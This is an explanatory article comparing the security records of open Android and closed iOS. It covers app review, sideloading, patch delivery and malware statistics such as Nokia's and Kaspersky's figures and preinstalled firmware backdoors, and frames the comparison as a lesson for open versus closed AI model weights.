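# The Security Record of Android and iOS, and What It Shows About Open and Closed AI Models

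## What is open and what is closed on Android and iOS

Android and iOS run nearly all of the world's smartphones. Google leads Android's development and publishes most of its code, and Samsung, Motorola, Xiaomi and many other companies ship it on phones they design. Apple writes iOS only for the iPhone, which it also designs and sells, and distributes most iPhone apps through its own store. This is why people usually call Android open and iOS closed.

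The security record of Android and iOS is relevant to artificial intelligence because AI developers face a related choice. They can publish a model's weights, its trained parameters, so that anyone can download and run it, or they can keep the weights private and offer access through their own service. Android, the more open system, and iOS, the more closed one, have both faced criminals and spies since 2008.

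For a phone, "open" can mean that outsiders can read the source code, that any company can build devices with the system, that users can install apps from wherever they like, or that owners can look inside a running device. Android is more open than iOS in all of these respects, but the size of the gap varies widely, and Google and Apple have both changed their rules since 2024.

### Four senses of openness

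Google publishes Android's source code through the Android Open Source Project (AOSP), mostly under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets companies change the code and sell the result without publishing their changes. Outsiders have much less say in how Google develops the code. According to Google's *AOSP frequently asked questions (FAQ)*, the company develops parts of each version in private and releases the source when the version is ready. Anyone may propose a change, but Google decides whether to accept it and copies accepted changes into an internal branch. Google's *Release lifecycle* makes clear that only its staff can access this branch.

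Android's public source code has lately fallen further behind the software on phones. Android Authority, in *Google will now only release Android source code twice a year* (2026), reported that Google was cutting its source releases from four a year to two, while still posting security patches every month. In September 2026 Google sent Pixel phones an interim release of Android 17 with new programming interfaces, but had not yet published the full source. GrapheneOS, a project that builds a privacy-minded variant of Android and depends on the public code, complained about this. IlSoftware.it, in *Android 17 rompe una vecchia regola dopo 15 anni*, could not establish whether it was a delay or a new policy. GrapheneOS also said in August that Google now gives the driver code for Pixel phones only to developers who fill in a form and wait, as Keverenge (2026) reported in *Google is making it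 harder to build custom ROMs for Pixel phones*. Google's own apps, including the Play Store, have always been proprietary. Apple publishes a few components of iOS, such as the browser engine WebKit and the core of the kernel, and keeps the rest closed.

Android and iOS differ most in who is free to build devices. Only Apple can make an iPhone or put iOS on its own hardware. Anyone can build an Android device, and Google concedes in its *Compatibility Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* that it cannot stop a company from launching one on an obsolete version. Google can, however, withhold the Android name and the licence for its apps. Most makers outside China want the Play Store on their phones, so the licence gives Google back much of the control it gives up by opening the code. How aggressively Google uses this control is disputed. In November 2026, GrapheneOS alleged that Google had threatened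 phone makers over their app licences for working with the project, as It's FOSS reported in *GrapheneOS Accuses Google of Kneecapping Android Partners With Pixel Exclusives*.

Android has always let users install apps from outside the official store, known as sideloading, once they switch on a setting. Google is adding a requirement called developer verification, an identity check on the people who make apps, which will expand worldwide from January 2027, as Xataka reported in *GrapheneOS acusa a Google de presionar a los fabricantes en su contra*. For most iPhone users, the App Store was the only source of apps until 2024, when Apple changed its rules in the European Union to comply with the Digital Markets Act, a competition law.

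Apple's exceptions are narrow and depend on the user's location. Apple's *About alternative app distribution* lists Brazil, Japan and the EU countries as the places where people can install an alternative app marketplace, an app for installing other apps. The EU is the only one of these places where they can also install an app straight from its developer's website. The user must be physically in the region and have an Apple account that belongs to it. A company that wants to run a marketplace in the EU needs Apple's authorisation. Under the terms in force since October 2026, it must also show that it is sound in one of several ways, such as a stock-market listing, an audit by a licensed accountant or a letter of credit for a million dollars. Elsewhere, the App Store remains the ordinary route.

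Owners who suspect spyware, and researchers who hunt for it, need to see what a running phone is doing. On some Android phones the owner can unlock the bootloader, the small program that starts the operating system, and then install a different system or gain "root", which is full administrative access. Google's *Check & fix Play Protect certification status* lists an unlocked bootloader, a rooted device and a modified system as the usual reasons a phone fails Google's certification check, and some banking apps do not work on phones that fail it. Apple does not offer unlocking, so researchers either find a flaw that lets them break into their own iPhone, known as jailbreaking, or apply to borrow one of Apple's special research iPhones. Ordinary security apps are of limited help on Android too. The testing laboratory AV-Comparatives notes in its *Mobile Security Review 2026* that successive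 Android versions have restricted what such apps can monitor, and that some vendors have dropped features as a result.

### Defences that both systems share

Despite these differences, the two systems protect their users in much the same way. Each app runs in a sandbox, a compartment with its own files and memory. The operating system blocks a torch app from opening a banking app's files, for example. Android does this by giving every app its own user account in the Linux kernel, a mechanism originally used to separate people sharing a computer. Apple calls the compartment a container, and its rules forbid apps to read outside it.

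Permissions let an app reach data and hardware outside its sandbox. An app must ask the user before it can use the camera, microphone, contacts or location. Since version 6.0, Android has asked for these permissions while the app is running instead of all at once at installation. Permissions are also a weak point that takes no technical skill to exploit. If a scammer persuades someone to give a fake delivery app access to text messages, the app can read login codes sent by the victim's bank, even though the sandbox is working as designed.

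Both systems also use code signing, but for different purposes. A signature is a value computed from a program with a secret key. Anyone can check it, and the check fails if a single byte of the program changes. On Android, developers sign apps with their own keys, which proves that an update comes from the same source as the original but not that the source is honest. On the iPhone, the chain of signatures leads back to Apple, even for apps from other marketplaces. Apple's *Changes for apps in the European Union* says that Apple encrypts and signs those apps itself. Code signing is therefore an ordinary integrity check on Android, while on iOS it also lets Apple decide what may run. Both systems also check the signature of each stage of the operating system as the phone starts.

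The last shared layer is in the hardware. iPhones keep encryption keys in the Secure Enclave, a processor isolated from the main one, and many Android phones keep them in a separate security chip through a feature called StrongBox. Newer processors add memory tagging, in which the chip labels small blocks of memory and stops a program that tries to access a block with the wrong label. This catches many of the programming errors that attackers depend on. Apple can design such a feature once and put it in all its new phones. On Android, whether a phone has the feature depends on which chip the maker chose and whether the maker turned the feature on, so two phones with the same version of Android may differ considerably in how hard they are to attack.

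### Who checks the apps and the devices

Every iOS app goes through a check that Apple calls notarization, in which automated scans and human reviewers look for known malware, confirm that the app works and does what its developer claims, and reject apps that download executable code or collect private data without the user's knowledge. An app in the App Store must also pass the rest of App Review, which adds Apple's rules on content, payments and quality. Apple (2025) describes notarization as less comprehensive than App Review, and leaves further vetting to whoever runs the alternative marketplace. Even for apps from outside the App Store, the phone checks at installation that nobody has tampered with the app and that it came through an authorised channel, and the app will no longer launch if Apple later identifies known malware in it. Apple's warnings about outside stores may still be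 right, but they deserve some caution because Apple has a financial interest. In the EU, it takes a standard commission of 26% on purchases through its own payment system and 5% on digital sales in apps from elsewhere.

Google also reviews apps before listing them in the Play Store, and it requires developers to verify their identity and disclose how they handle data. This review does not cover apps from other sources. Google Play Protect, a scanner on the phone, checks apps from any source when the user installs them and rescans the device from time to time. Google says that when Play Protect finds a potentially harmful app (PHA), its category for software that puts users or their data at risk, it may show a warning, disable the app or remove it. If Play Protect has not scanned an app before, it may ask the user to send the app to Google for code analysis. It may also block an unverified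 app that requests permissions common in financial fraud.

Play Protect is on by default, but the user can switch it off. An iPhone app must have Apple's approval before anyone can install it, whichever store it comes from, whereas a sideloaded Android app needs no advance approval and is first checked on the user's phone, if Play Protect is on.

Google also certifies devices. According to Google's *Android Compatibility program overview*, a maker uses the AOSP code to build a device that meets the hardware and software requirements in the published Compatibility Definition Document, then runs the free Compatibility Test Suite on it. The maker can then seek a licence for Google's apps. Google calls the finished product a "Play Protect certified" device, which is confusing because Play Protect is also the name of Google's separate app scanner.

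Uncertified Android includes Amazon's Fire tablets, community projects such as LineageOS, and phones in mainland China, where Google's services are typically unavailable. AV-Comparatives points out that these usually lack Play Protect, the built-in malware scanner. Google warns that uncertified devices may not be secure and may not get updates. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but GrapheneOS is also uncertified, and its developers' main purpose is security. A device may lack certification because its maker cut corners or because it deliberately removed Google's software.

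### How a fix reaches a phone

When Apple learns of a flaw in iOS, it writes the fix, tests it on its own phones and sends it directly to users. Most fixes come in ordinary software updates, but Apple has a faster channel, Background Security Improvements, for urgent fixes to the browser and some system libraries. The channel, described in Help Net Security's *Apple starts issuing lightweight security updates between software releases*, began with iOS 26.1 and replaced Rapid Security Responses. For example, Apple used it to patch WebKit on 17 March 2026, according to its *Background Security Improvements by date*.

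An Android fix goes through more companies than an iOS fix before it reaches phones. *Google wants to make Android phones safer* (Android Authority, 2025) describes the process. A researcher reports a flaw privately, Google's security team confirms it and rates its severity, and engineers write a patch. Google cannot send the patch directly to every phone, because the phones run versions of Android that other companies have altered. Publishing it immediately would show attackers where the flaw is before those companies had fixed their own versions, so Google sends device makers and chip makers a private bulletin about a month before it publishes the Android Security Bulletin. Each maker merges the patch into its own version of Android, tests it and sometimes has to modify it. In some regions, the mobile carrier must also approve the update before phones receive it.

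Fixes for chips involve another supplier. Google's bulletin for April 2026 (Google, 2026) has two "patch levels", which are dates that a phone displays to show which fixes it contains. The 1 April level covered a flaw in Android's common code, which a maker could fix in much the same way on all its phones. The 5 April level added a flaw in StrongBox, with separate entries for parts from Google, NXP, STMicroelectronics and Thales. Google referred readers to the last three suppliers for details of their entries. A maker with an affected NXP part needed a fix specific to that part.

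Google has tried to deliver Android fixes faster in two ways. Since Android 10 it has been able to update some modules of the system directly through Google Play, without the device maker. In 2025 it limited its monthly security bulletins to urgent fixes and moved the rest to quarterly bulletins, so that makers would have less to merge in most months (Android Enterprise, *Change in cadence of Android Security Bulletins*, 2025). GrapheneOS objected that makers now hold the details of many flaws for several months before the public fix, and that a leak from any of dozens of companies would help attackers. Android Authority, which reported the objection, called the danger hypothetical. Google still controls only the first few steps in getting a fix to most Android phones, whereas Apple controls every step for the iPhone.

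### The vocabulary of attacks

Malware is software written to harm or exploit the person whose device it runs on. Common kinds on phones include fake versions of popular apps that steal money or passwords, and stalkerware, which a jealous partner might install to secretly track someone's messages and movements.

Many attacks start with a flaw in the phone's own software, without a malicious app. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers use before its maker has a fix. The March 2026 Android update fixed one that was already being used against selected targets (Help Net Security, 2026, *Android's March 2026 security patch fixes over 100 flaws*). Once a fix exists, the flaw becomes an n-day, and it still works on every phone that lacks the update. An owner whose phone maker took until June to deliver the March fix would have been exposed all spring. Attackers value n-days because they can find the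 flaw by comparing the code before and after the fix. Slow and missing updates leave criminals a very large group of targets for widely known flaws (Arntz, 2026, *Google issues Android security updates*).

Because of the sandbox, an attacker usually needs more than one flaw to take over a modern phone. An exploit is code or data that takes advantage of a flaw, and an exploit chain uses several flaws in sequence. A hostile web page might use one flaw to run the attacker's code inside the browser, a second to escape the browser's sandbox, and a third to take over the kernel, which controls everything else.

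A zero-click attack works without any action by the victim, such as opening a link or approving an installation. The Cybernews article *Millions of Android phones face massive hacking risk* described a zero-click flaw, fixed by Google in November 2026, in the code that creates thumbnails of videos and photos. A phone may create thumbnails automatically when a file arrives, so a malformed video could in principle run an attacker's code. Google had not confirmed any attack that used the flaw.

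## Three explanations of the security difference

Android and iOS share most of their basic defences, so any difference in security would have to come from something else. Apple points to its control over which apps people can install. Google and several independent specialists reply that a phone can be open without being much less safe, and some add that Apple's restrictions protect the most skilled attackers. A group of academic researchers points instead to which companies deliver security fixes and whether anyone pays them to do it.

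### Central control protects users

In June 2021, Apple published *Building a Trusted Ecosystem for Millions of Apps* while urging American lawmakers to reject a bill that it said would weaken the iPhone's security (Gurman, 2021, *Apple says third-party app stores would leave iPhone users vulnerable to scammers*). In October, it published a second paper under the same title, a threat analysis of sideloading.

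According to the October paper, most criminals reach phones by tricking someone into installing an app that looks like a parcel tracker, a bank or a popular game, and on Android they mostly do so through websites and unofficial stores. Whoever controls installation therefore controls the criminals' main route, which App Review is meant to close. It checks for malware, copies of other companies' apps, and permissions that an app has no use for, such as microphone access for a weather app. With sideloading, users would have to judge apps for themselves, which Apple considers very difficult even for experts.

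Some malicious apps get through anyway, but Apple argues that a single store can contain them by removing them for everyone and blocking later variants. Its example is XcodeGhost, malware that spread through a tampered copy of Xcode, the program developers use to write iPhone apps. Because the infected apps were all in the App Store, Apple could find and remove them. According to research Apple cites, criminals on Android simply move a malicious app to another store.

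Apple's last premise is that sideloading would make many attacks on iPhones cheaper. Criminals can rarely attack iPhones at scale today, but cheaper attacks would draw in more of them and justify new tools. Those tools would also threaten people who never meant to sideload. Their school or employer might require an app that its developer offers only outside the App Store, or they might mistake a fake page for the App Store. Apple adds that studies have found far more infections on Android than on iPhones.

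Apple's best evidence comes from abuse of the certificates it gives large organisations to distribute private apps to their employees outside the App Store. Criminals obtained such certificates and used them to spread Goontact, spyware hidden in fake video-chat apps. Facebook used its certificate to distribute an app that collected people's browsing and messages. Apple concludes that abuse would be much worse if any developer could distribute apps this way.

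Not all of these examples support Apple's argument. Apple's review missed the apps carrying XcodeGhost, which were in the App Store. Goontact took text messages, photos and locations from Android phones, but on iPhones it could get only contacts and device identifiers. That suggests iOS itself limited the damage after Apple's controls on which apps can be installed had failed. In its worst case, Apple also assumes that it could not revoke a bad developer's certificate, but in the EU it has kept the power to block outside apps.

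The October paper is about apps and barely covers updates. Academics argue that one company can patch phones faster than many companies can. Thomas, in the Cambridge doctoral thesis *Security metrics for computer systems*, treats Android's long update pipeline as a drawback of its openness, and notes that Apple can take in fixes from outside projects and ship them straight to users. *Vulnerability, Where Art Thou?* (2024), a study of flaws in Android phones' main chips, traces the extra delay in patching to the handover from chip maker to phone maker, a step that Apple's and Microsoft's systems avoid.

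Apple has a commercial interest in opposing sideloading, which would make its App Store commission difficult or impossible to collect, as Fortune (2022) pointed out. Apple also admits a limit to its argument, describing state spyware as expensive, aimed at particular people and usually not delivered through apps. Controlling which apps people can install therefore does little to stop it.

### Openness costs little security

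Google presents Android's openness as a design decision. Apple-style vetting was gaining ground when Google planned the system, but Google says in its Android Security Paper (2026) that it could not restrict where apps come from on an open platform. Android itself therefore needed a stronger security model to restrain apps after installation. Adrian Ludwig, then Google's lead engineer for Android security, also argued that letting outside programmers inspect the code helps keep it secure (Vanian, 2016, *How Google Tries to Keep Android Devices Safe*). This argument is somewhat weaker now that Google publishes the code less often.

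Google still holds that openness and security go together. It said so on the Android Developers Blog (2025) when it explained developer verification and promised that developers could still distribute apps outside the Play Store. After experienced users complained, Google added a way to install software from unverified developers, and Forsythe (2026) announced the change in *Android developer verification*. Google is adding a central control while it defends openness, so it presumably does not think that protections on the phone are enough by themselves.

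In *Letter to the US Senate Judiciary Committee on App Stores* (2022), Bruce Schneier, a security technologist who teaches at the Harvard Kennedy School, supported two bills, one of which would have required Apple to let people install apps from outside its store. He argued that app review is only one layer of defence. Sophisticated malware often has to break through the operating system's restrictions, and Apple could enforce those restrictions on an app from any source. He also argued that other stores need not be worse than Apple's. A small store could examine each app more carefully than Apple can, because Apple receives so many, and people who trust only Apple could keep using only its store.

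Schneier then describes the gatekeepers' mistakes. Apple and Google approved stalkerware for years before campaigners persuaded them to ban it. Apple also removed an app that detected secret jailbreaking, which could have helped people with hidden spyware on their phones. At the Chinese government's request, it removed VPN apps, which help people evade censorship, from its Chinese store. Google bars ad- and tracker-blocking apps from the Play Store, but Android users can get them elsewhere. Schneier argues that a company has to be infallible if it has a veto, but only reliable if people can ignore its advice.

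Apple answered Schneier in March 2022, in a letter that 9to5Mac described in *Apple blasts Android malware in fierce pushback against iOS sideloading*. Apple argued that most malware gets onto phones by tricking users and that app review is a high barrier to the most common scams. It agreed with Schneier that state-sponsored attackers could defeat a phone's security controls but called them a rare threat, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Apple presses U.S. lawmakers on dangers of 'sideloading' apps* (2022).

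Apple has the stronger argument on ordinary crime, because a sandbox cannot protect someone who has willingly granted permissions to a scammer's app. But Apple's reply does not show that only Apple can review apps. A careful rival store could catch the same scams, so the dispute depends on whether rival stores would be careful. Apple says the amount of malware in Android's unofficial stores proves that they are not. The two sides also disagree about how well the personal computer, on which people can install anything, has turned out. Apple points to PCs riddled with viruses, while Schneier thinks the results have been "actually pretty good".

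People who investigate spyware argue that openness helps against the most skilled attackers. Bill Marczak is a researcher at Citizen Lab, which tracks spyware used against journalists and activists. He told MIT Technology Review, in remarks that 9to5Mac repeated, that the iPhone's restrictions keep out most attackers, but the best will find a way in, and the same restrictions will then hide them from investigators. Researchers want access to an iPhone's files, system logs and list of running programs, according to MacRumors' *Apple Not Trying Hard Enough to Protect Users Against Surveillance, Researchers Say* (2021). If Marczak is right, a low count of infected iPhones partly reflects how hard they are to examine.

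Google makes money when many companies sell phones with its apps and search engine on them, so it gains from an open Android that buyers trust. App developers also have a stake. The Coalition for App Fairness' *Reality Check* (2021) says that the device provides the security, not the App Store, and attacks Apple's commission in the same passage. Schneier's letter mentions no business interest in app stores. The digital-rights group EFF (2022), which doesn't sell apps, also accused Apple of passing off anticompetitive rules as good security practice.

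### Openness is the wrong variable

Phones that run the same open system can differ greatly in how well their makers maintain them, so researchers who study Android updates doubt that openness explains much of the difference in security. They think it matters more who can deliver a fix, who pays for it, how old and cheap the phone is, and whether its owner is worth attacking.

Open-source systems can still deliver fixes quickly. Thomas notes that Debian and Ubuntu, two open-source systems for computers, also take in fixes from many outside projects but ship them directly to users. Microsoft does the same for Windows, though many companies make the machines it runs on. On most Android phones, the manufacturer has to act before users get a fix. *Security Metrics for the Android Ecosystem* (Thomas, Beresford and Rice, 2015) used data from volunteers' phones to find where updates got stuck. Once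 a new version appeared on one phone of a given model, it spread through that model much faster than Android versions spread in general, so the paper attributes the delay mainly to manufacturers, not users. Google's own Nexus phones did considerably better than the rest.

Thomas and colleagues compare the phone market to the market for used cars, in which sellers know which cars are bad and buyers do not. Buyers who cannot tell which phones will get updates will not pay more for those that do, so makers have little reason to provide updates.

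Farhang, Laszka and Grossklags (2017), in *An Economic Study of the Effect of Android Platform Fragmentation on Security*, turned this into a model of two competing makers. Each chooses how far to modify Android, how good its security updates will be, and then its price. Its profit is

pD − C(z − Z)² − Sq²(z − Z)²

where p is the price, D the market share, q the quality of the updates, and z − Z the distance between the maker's version and Google's. C and S set the cost of modifying the system and of keeping the modified version secure. A buyer's benefit from the phone is

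βq − p − T(x − z)²

where x is the version the buyer would like best, T is how much a poor match matters, and β is how much the buyer cares about security.

If buyers ignore security, β is zero. Better updates then raise neither the price a maker can charge nor its market share, but they still cost money, so a maker that has modified Android does best by providing none. The paper suggests that a regulator could fine makers whose security falls below a minimum. The model is a simplified account of incentives and does not include Apple. It also assumes that no maker offers better security than Google, which leaves out projects such as GrapheneOS.

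A phone's age and price affect its security because each year of support costs the manufacturer money. *Data Security on Mobile Devices* (2021), a review of the field, found that cheap and mid-range Android phones rarely, if ever, receive updates. *50 Shades of Support* (Acar, Tuncay and colleagues, 2024) examined the official update records of Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo and Google. Samsung typically moves a phone from monthly updates to quarterly and then twice-yearly ones before support ends. Some versions of a single Samsung model stopped getting updates years before others, depending on the country. Google's phones received regular monthly updates for as long as they were supported.

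How attackers choose victims is harder to study. Apple distinguishes criminals, who want many victims at low cost, from states, which spend heavily on a few. A criminal would look for phones with old software, while a spy would attack whatever phone the target carries. This is plausible, but the update studies measure which phones have known flaws, and Thomas and colleagues caution that a vulnerable phone will not necessarily be attacked.

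Defenders of central control have a good answer to much of this. Android has many makers with weak incentives because Google lets many companies modify and sell it, so openness may be the underlying cause. Thomas's thesis concludes that Android, with so many phones unpatched, is protected by how hard it is to get malicious code past the official store. In slides on their 2015 study, Thomas and colleagues also hypothesized that Apple's model is more secure.

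These researchers are not entirely independent of Google, which benefits when other phone makers are blamed for slow updates. Google helped fund Thomas's doctoral work with a research award, and Tuncay works there. But Acar and colleagues published their data and code, so others can check the result.

### Where the explanations part

The three explanations lead to different expectations on four questions of fact.

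| Question | If central control protects users | If openness costs little | If openness is the wrong variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| How common is malware on each system? | Clearly more common on Android, even on new and expensive phones | Rare on both for careful users, with some iPhone spyware undiscovered | More common on Android, but mainly on old, cheap or neglected phones |
| How much harm do apps from outside the official store add? | A great deal, and opening iOS would endanger even people who avoid them | Little, if the phone restrains apps and other stores review them well | It depends on who runs the store and whether the phone has current fixes |
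| How fast do fixes reach phones? | Fastest on iPhones, because Apple needs nobody else's help | Later on many Android phones, but other defences limit the damage | As varied among Android makers as between Android and iOS, with Google's phones close to Apple's |
| What do high-end attacks cost, and who suffers them? | iPhone attacks cost more and reach fewer people | Android attacks cost about as much or more, and iPhone victims take longer to find out | Costs follow the value of the targets, and mass attacks hit outdated phones on either system |

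Comparing all Android phones with all iPhones cannot show which explanation is right, because Apple and the update researchers both expect Android to do worse. Comparisons within Android distinguish their explanations better. If a new, well-supported Android phone is nearly as safe as an iPhone, the maker's conduct matters more than the open platform. If it is still much less safe, that supports Apple's explanation. The arrival of other iPhone app stores in the EU is a weak test of Apple's forecast, because Apple still checks their apps.

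The fourth question is the hardest to answer with counts of victims, because few known iPhone infections could mean either that attacks are rare or that investigators miss them. The prices exploit brokers offer help here because they do not depend on anyone finding a victim.

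## How common malware is on each platform

Testing the three explanations against the malware record requires an infection rate, which is the share of phones that carry malware. Most published figures measure something else.

### Four ways to count malware

The easiest figure to produce is a sample count, the number of different malicious programs that a security company has collected. Criminals make many slightly altered copies of the same program to avoid detection, so a sample count mostly reflects how many copies they make, and it can rise while infections fall. *Threat Intelligence Report 2021* (2021), from the Finnish network-equipment maker Nokia, reports that the company's laboratory held about 33.4 million Android samples, 13.7% more than a year earlier, but that the share of mobile devices with an infection in an average month had roughly halved, from 0.23% to 0.12%.

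A count of blocked attacks is the number of times a company's software stopped an attack on its customers' phones, and one customer can account for dozens of them. Shivam, in *India tops APAC in mobile threat detections as attacks turn more targeted*, reported figures from the Russian security company Kaspersky for eight Asia-Pacific markets. Average detections per affected user rose from 4.9 to 7.3 in the year to early 2026, while the number of affected users fell.

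Google's Play Protect provides the closest thing to a census. It runs by default on certified Android devices, so Google can calculate the share of scanned devices on which it found a potentially harmful app (PHA), including devices whose owners suspected nothing. The rate misses malware that Google does not recognise, devices without Play Protect, and devices where malware has turned it off. Google also decides what counts as harmful and has a commercial interest in a low rate.

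A forensic scan looks for traces that spyware leaves in a phone's logs. It can find infections that an ordinary scanner would miss, including those that arrive through a web page or a message and never install an app. But the resulting infection rate covers only people who asked for a scan or whose employers arranged one, and they may be quite different from other phone owners.

### The early figures

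Android's reputation for having nearly all the mobile malware began with counts of malware samples. In its mobile threat report for the end of 2012, the Finnish security company F-Secure attributed 79% of that year's new families and variants to Android and 0.7% to iOS. These figures are good evidence that criminals were writing malware for Android, but they are little help in estimating the risk to any one phone, because a family that reached a million phones counts the same as one that reached none.

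Google's 2018 figures are more useful because they are infection rates. Google found a potentially harmful application (PHA) on 0.66% of devices running Android 5 (Lollipop) and 0.06% of devices running Android 9 (Pie). The rate was eleven times higher on the older version, although both are versions of the same open system and let people install apps from anywhere.

Better defences in Pie probably explain some of the difference, but not necessarily all of it. Lollipop came out in 2014, so phones running it had had years to pick up bad apps, while Pie had been out for only a few months. People who owned a Pie phone in 2018 had also mostly bought a recent, well-supported model, and may have been less tempted by pirated apps. Google's rates are consistent with the view that a phone's age and upkeep matter more than openness, but they don't show how much of the difference comes from the software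 and how much from the owners.

Google's rates are at least plausible in size, because Nokia, which had different commercial interests and used a different method, also found rates below 1%. According to Digital Trends, Google found infections on 0.64% of Android devices in the first quarter of 2016 and 0.77% in the second. Nokia, which monitored mobile networks, found a monthly rate for smartphones of 0.49% in the first half of that year and 0.9% in the second half.

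### Apple's figure of 15 to 47 times

In October 2021, Apple opened its case against sideloading by saying that Android devices had 15 to 47 times more malware infections than iPhones. It cited Nokia's threat reports for 2019 and 2020 as the source.

Nokia based these reports on network traffic rather than on inspections of phones. Mobile and broadband companies install its NetGuard product in their networks, where it examines traffic for signs of malware, such as a device contacting a server that criminals use to send instructions or taking part in an attack on a website. Nokia (2018) reported monitoring more than 150 million devices. This method has an advantage over scanners because the phone's maker does not control it, so the network can check iPhone and Android traffic in the same way.

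The 47 comes from the 2019 report. According to Panda Security, Nokia found that 47.15% of infections were on Android devices, 35.82% on Windows computers, 16.17% on internet-connected gadgets, and less than 1% on iPhones. Apple seems to have divided 47.15 by 1. If iPhones made up the whole remainder, their share was 0.86% and the ratio was about 55. The 15 must then come from the 2020 report.

These are shares of all infections, and they take no account of how many phones of each kind there were. Panda Security, for example, wrongly concluded that an Android device was nearly fifty times more likely to be infected. To see the size of the mistake, imagine a network with 3 million Android phones and 1 million iPhones, roughly the worldwide proportion. Suppose that 4,700 of the Android phones and 100 of the iPhones are infected, which is Apple's ratio of 47 to 1. The infection rates are then

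4,700 / 3,000,000 = 1.57 per 1,000 Android phones

100 / 1,000,000 = 0.10 per 1,000 iPhones

An Android phone in this network is about 16 times as likely to be infected, rather than 47 times. The same correction reduces 15 to 5. A network with equal numbers of Android phones and iPhones would need no correction. The true ratio therefore depends on the mix of phones on the networks Nokia monitored, which can't be worked out from its infection shares alone.

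A second problem is that the ratio fell by two-thirds between one report and the next, although neither phone system changed that much in a year. There are so few iPhone infections that a single new malware family, or a new way of recognising an old one, can change the ratio a lot. The shares also depend on other devices. Toulas, in *Nokia’s 2020 Report Shows Mobile and IoT Threat Explosion*, noted that connected gadgets went from 16.17% to 32.72% of infections in that same year, which reduces the share left for phones without making any phone safer.

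Gaps in detection may also make iPhones look less infected than they are. Analysts can recognise a program's traffic only after someone has studied the program or its servers, and they have had tens of millions of Android samples to learn from. Government spyware that infects a few hundred iPhones and hides among ordinary web traffic could easily escape notice.

Even so, Nokia's data show more infections on Android than on iPhones every year. In 2016 Android accounted for 81% of infections, against 4% for iPhones and other mobile devices combined, so Android had at least 20 times as many as iPhones. In the 2021 report Android had 50.31%, and iPhones no longer had their own category. If iPhones made up all of the 3.73% that Nokia labelled "other", Android would still have had 13 times as many infections. Ordinary malware was much more common on Android than on iPhones up to 2021, perhaps five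 to sixteen times as common per phone if the mix of phones on these networks matched the worldwide mix. Apple's headline figure overstates the difference in risk per phone, but Apple is right that the risk was higher on Android.

Nokia blamed Android's "open environment" and third-party app stores, as Apple does. The traffic data cannot confirm this explanation because they do not record how each phone became infected.

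### Kaspersky's counts since 2025

Kaspersky publishes the most detailed current figures, but they cover only Android and come from customers who agree to share data. In 2025, Kaspersky blocked 14,059,465 attacks by malware, adware or unwanted software, or about 1.17 million a month. Adware, which makes money by showing people unwanted ads, accounted for 62% of detections. Kaspersky also found 815,735 new malicious installation packages, nearly a third fewer than in 2024. However, packages for banking Trojans, which steal login details for bank accounts, rose several-fold to 255,090.

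These figures can't be compared directly with older ones, because Kaspersky changed its method in the third quarter of 2025. Kaspersky's *IT threat evolution in Q2 2025. Mobile statistics*, which used the old method, counted 10.71 million blocked attacks in one quarter, about three-quarters of the new method's total for all of 2025. Apple's 2021 paper quoted Kaspersky's older figure of nearly 6 million attacks a month in 2020. The monthly average for 2025 is a fifth of that, but nobody outside Kaspersky can tell how much of the fall is due to the new method. Kaspersky recalculated its 2024 data, so comparisons from 2024 onward are sound.

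By the new method, attacks have kept falling. Kaspersky's *IT threat evolution in Q1 2026. Mobile statistics* reports a drop from 3,239,244 in the last quarter of 2025 to 2,676,328 in the first quarter of 2026. Kaspersky warned that this did not mean a lower risk, because most of the drop was in adware and other unwanted apps, and the number of people affected had stayed fairly stable. Its *IT threat evolution in Q2 2026. Mobile statistics* reports a further drop to 1,996,823 in the second quarter, while the number of malicious packages fell only slightly, from 306,070 to 304,128.

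Creduz, a family of banking Trojans, made up a much larger share of new samples in the second quarter than before, but Kaspersky saw little of it on customers' phones. The company suspects that the criminals were producing many test versions before a larger campaign.

There is no comparable figure for iPhones. Kaspersky counts attacks on Android devices but not on iPhones, though it does describe notable iOS threats such as SparkCat, which steals cryptocurrency and appeared in both official app stores in early 2026. In the notes to its paper, Apple supports the Kaspersky figure partly with a Kaspersky article called "Why there's no antivirus for iOS".

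### Malware that comes with the phone

Some Android devices have malware before their owners install anything, because someone has added it to the firmware, the software a device ships with. The owner cannot remove it in the usual way, and following advice about where to get apps does not prevent it.

The most common malware among Kaspersky's customers in the second quarter of 2026 was a preinstalled version of a Trojan called Triada. Of the customers who encountered any malware, 9.35% encountered this version, up from 7.09% in the first quarter. Four other preinstalled versions of Triada were also among the top twenty. These percentages exclude customers who encountered no malware and everyone without Kaspersky's software. They also understate banking malware relative to Triada, because the many variants of the banking Trojan Mamont are ranked separately, while a single version of Triada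 covers a wide range of devices.

Keenadu, which Kaspersky uncovered in late 2025, shows how compromised firmware can defeat Android's defences. Its developers put malicious code into a library that every Android app loads when it starts, so a copy of the malware runs inside each app, where the sandbox doesn't stop it. Keenadu's operators can send it new modules over the internet, for example to replace someone's search results or create false advertising views.

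Phone makers can repair their own firmware, and some apparently have. Kaspersky thinks these repairs probably explain why attacks by certain preinstalled Trojans fell in the second quarter.

The affected phones tend to be cheap. Help Net Security's *Low-cost Android phones are arriving with malware that owners can’t uninstall* (2026) describes a malware campaign that the security company Bitdefender named Midnight Mimosa. Bitdefender found the malware on thousands of budget phones in more than 150 countries. Many were counterfeits with names such as "S25 Ultra", and the two most common models were from the small brands Cubot and Doogee. The malware can read the screen and text messages, but Bitdefender saw it used only for advertising fraud and for renting out victims' internet connections.

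Cybernews' *Bargain Android phones ship with preinstalled malware, and users can’t delete it* also reports that the top fifteen entries accounted for 35.8% of the infected devices, so a buyer could not have avoided the problem by skipping two or three bad models.

The largest recent case mainly involved television boxes. In November 2026 Google shut down the servers behind XCPE, a backdoor in more than 1.3 million Android devices, and banned the Chinese manufacturer Videostrong from making certified Android devices, according to Help Net Security's *Google disrupts XCPE botnet, bans the company behind it* (2026). Google believes Videostrong built the backdoor itself and sold access to criminals. invidis' *Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the security provider Trend AI separately counted about 1.47 million infected devices between June and early October, most of them in Malaysia, Brazil,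 Iraq, Mexico and Taiwan.

Videostrong sold Google-certified products, according to Cybernews' *Certified Android TV maker Videostrong backdoored its own devices*, so Google's usual warning about uncertified devices would not have protected these buyers. The company disguised its code to pass Google's security tests and loaded the malware after a customer first switched the box on. Google has since tightened its firmware checks on certified television devices.

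XCPE may also have kept some of the worst cases out of Google's infection rates, which look like the most reliable statistic. The malware switched off Play Protect by rewriting an Android setting, so infected devices no longer had a working scanner to report the infection. Google estimated that its action also cut criminals off from at least 10 million other compromised devices, which they had gained control of in different ways.

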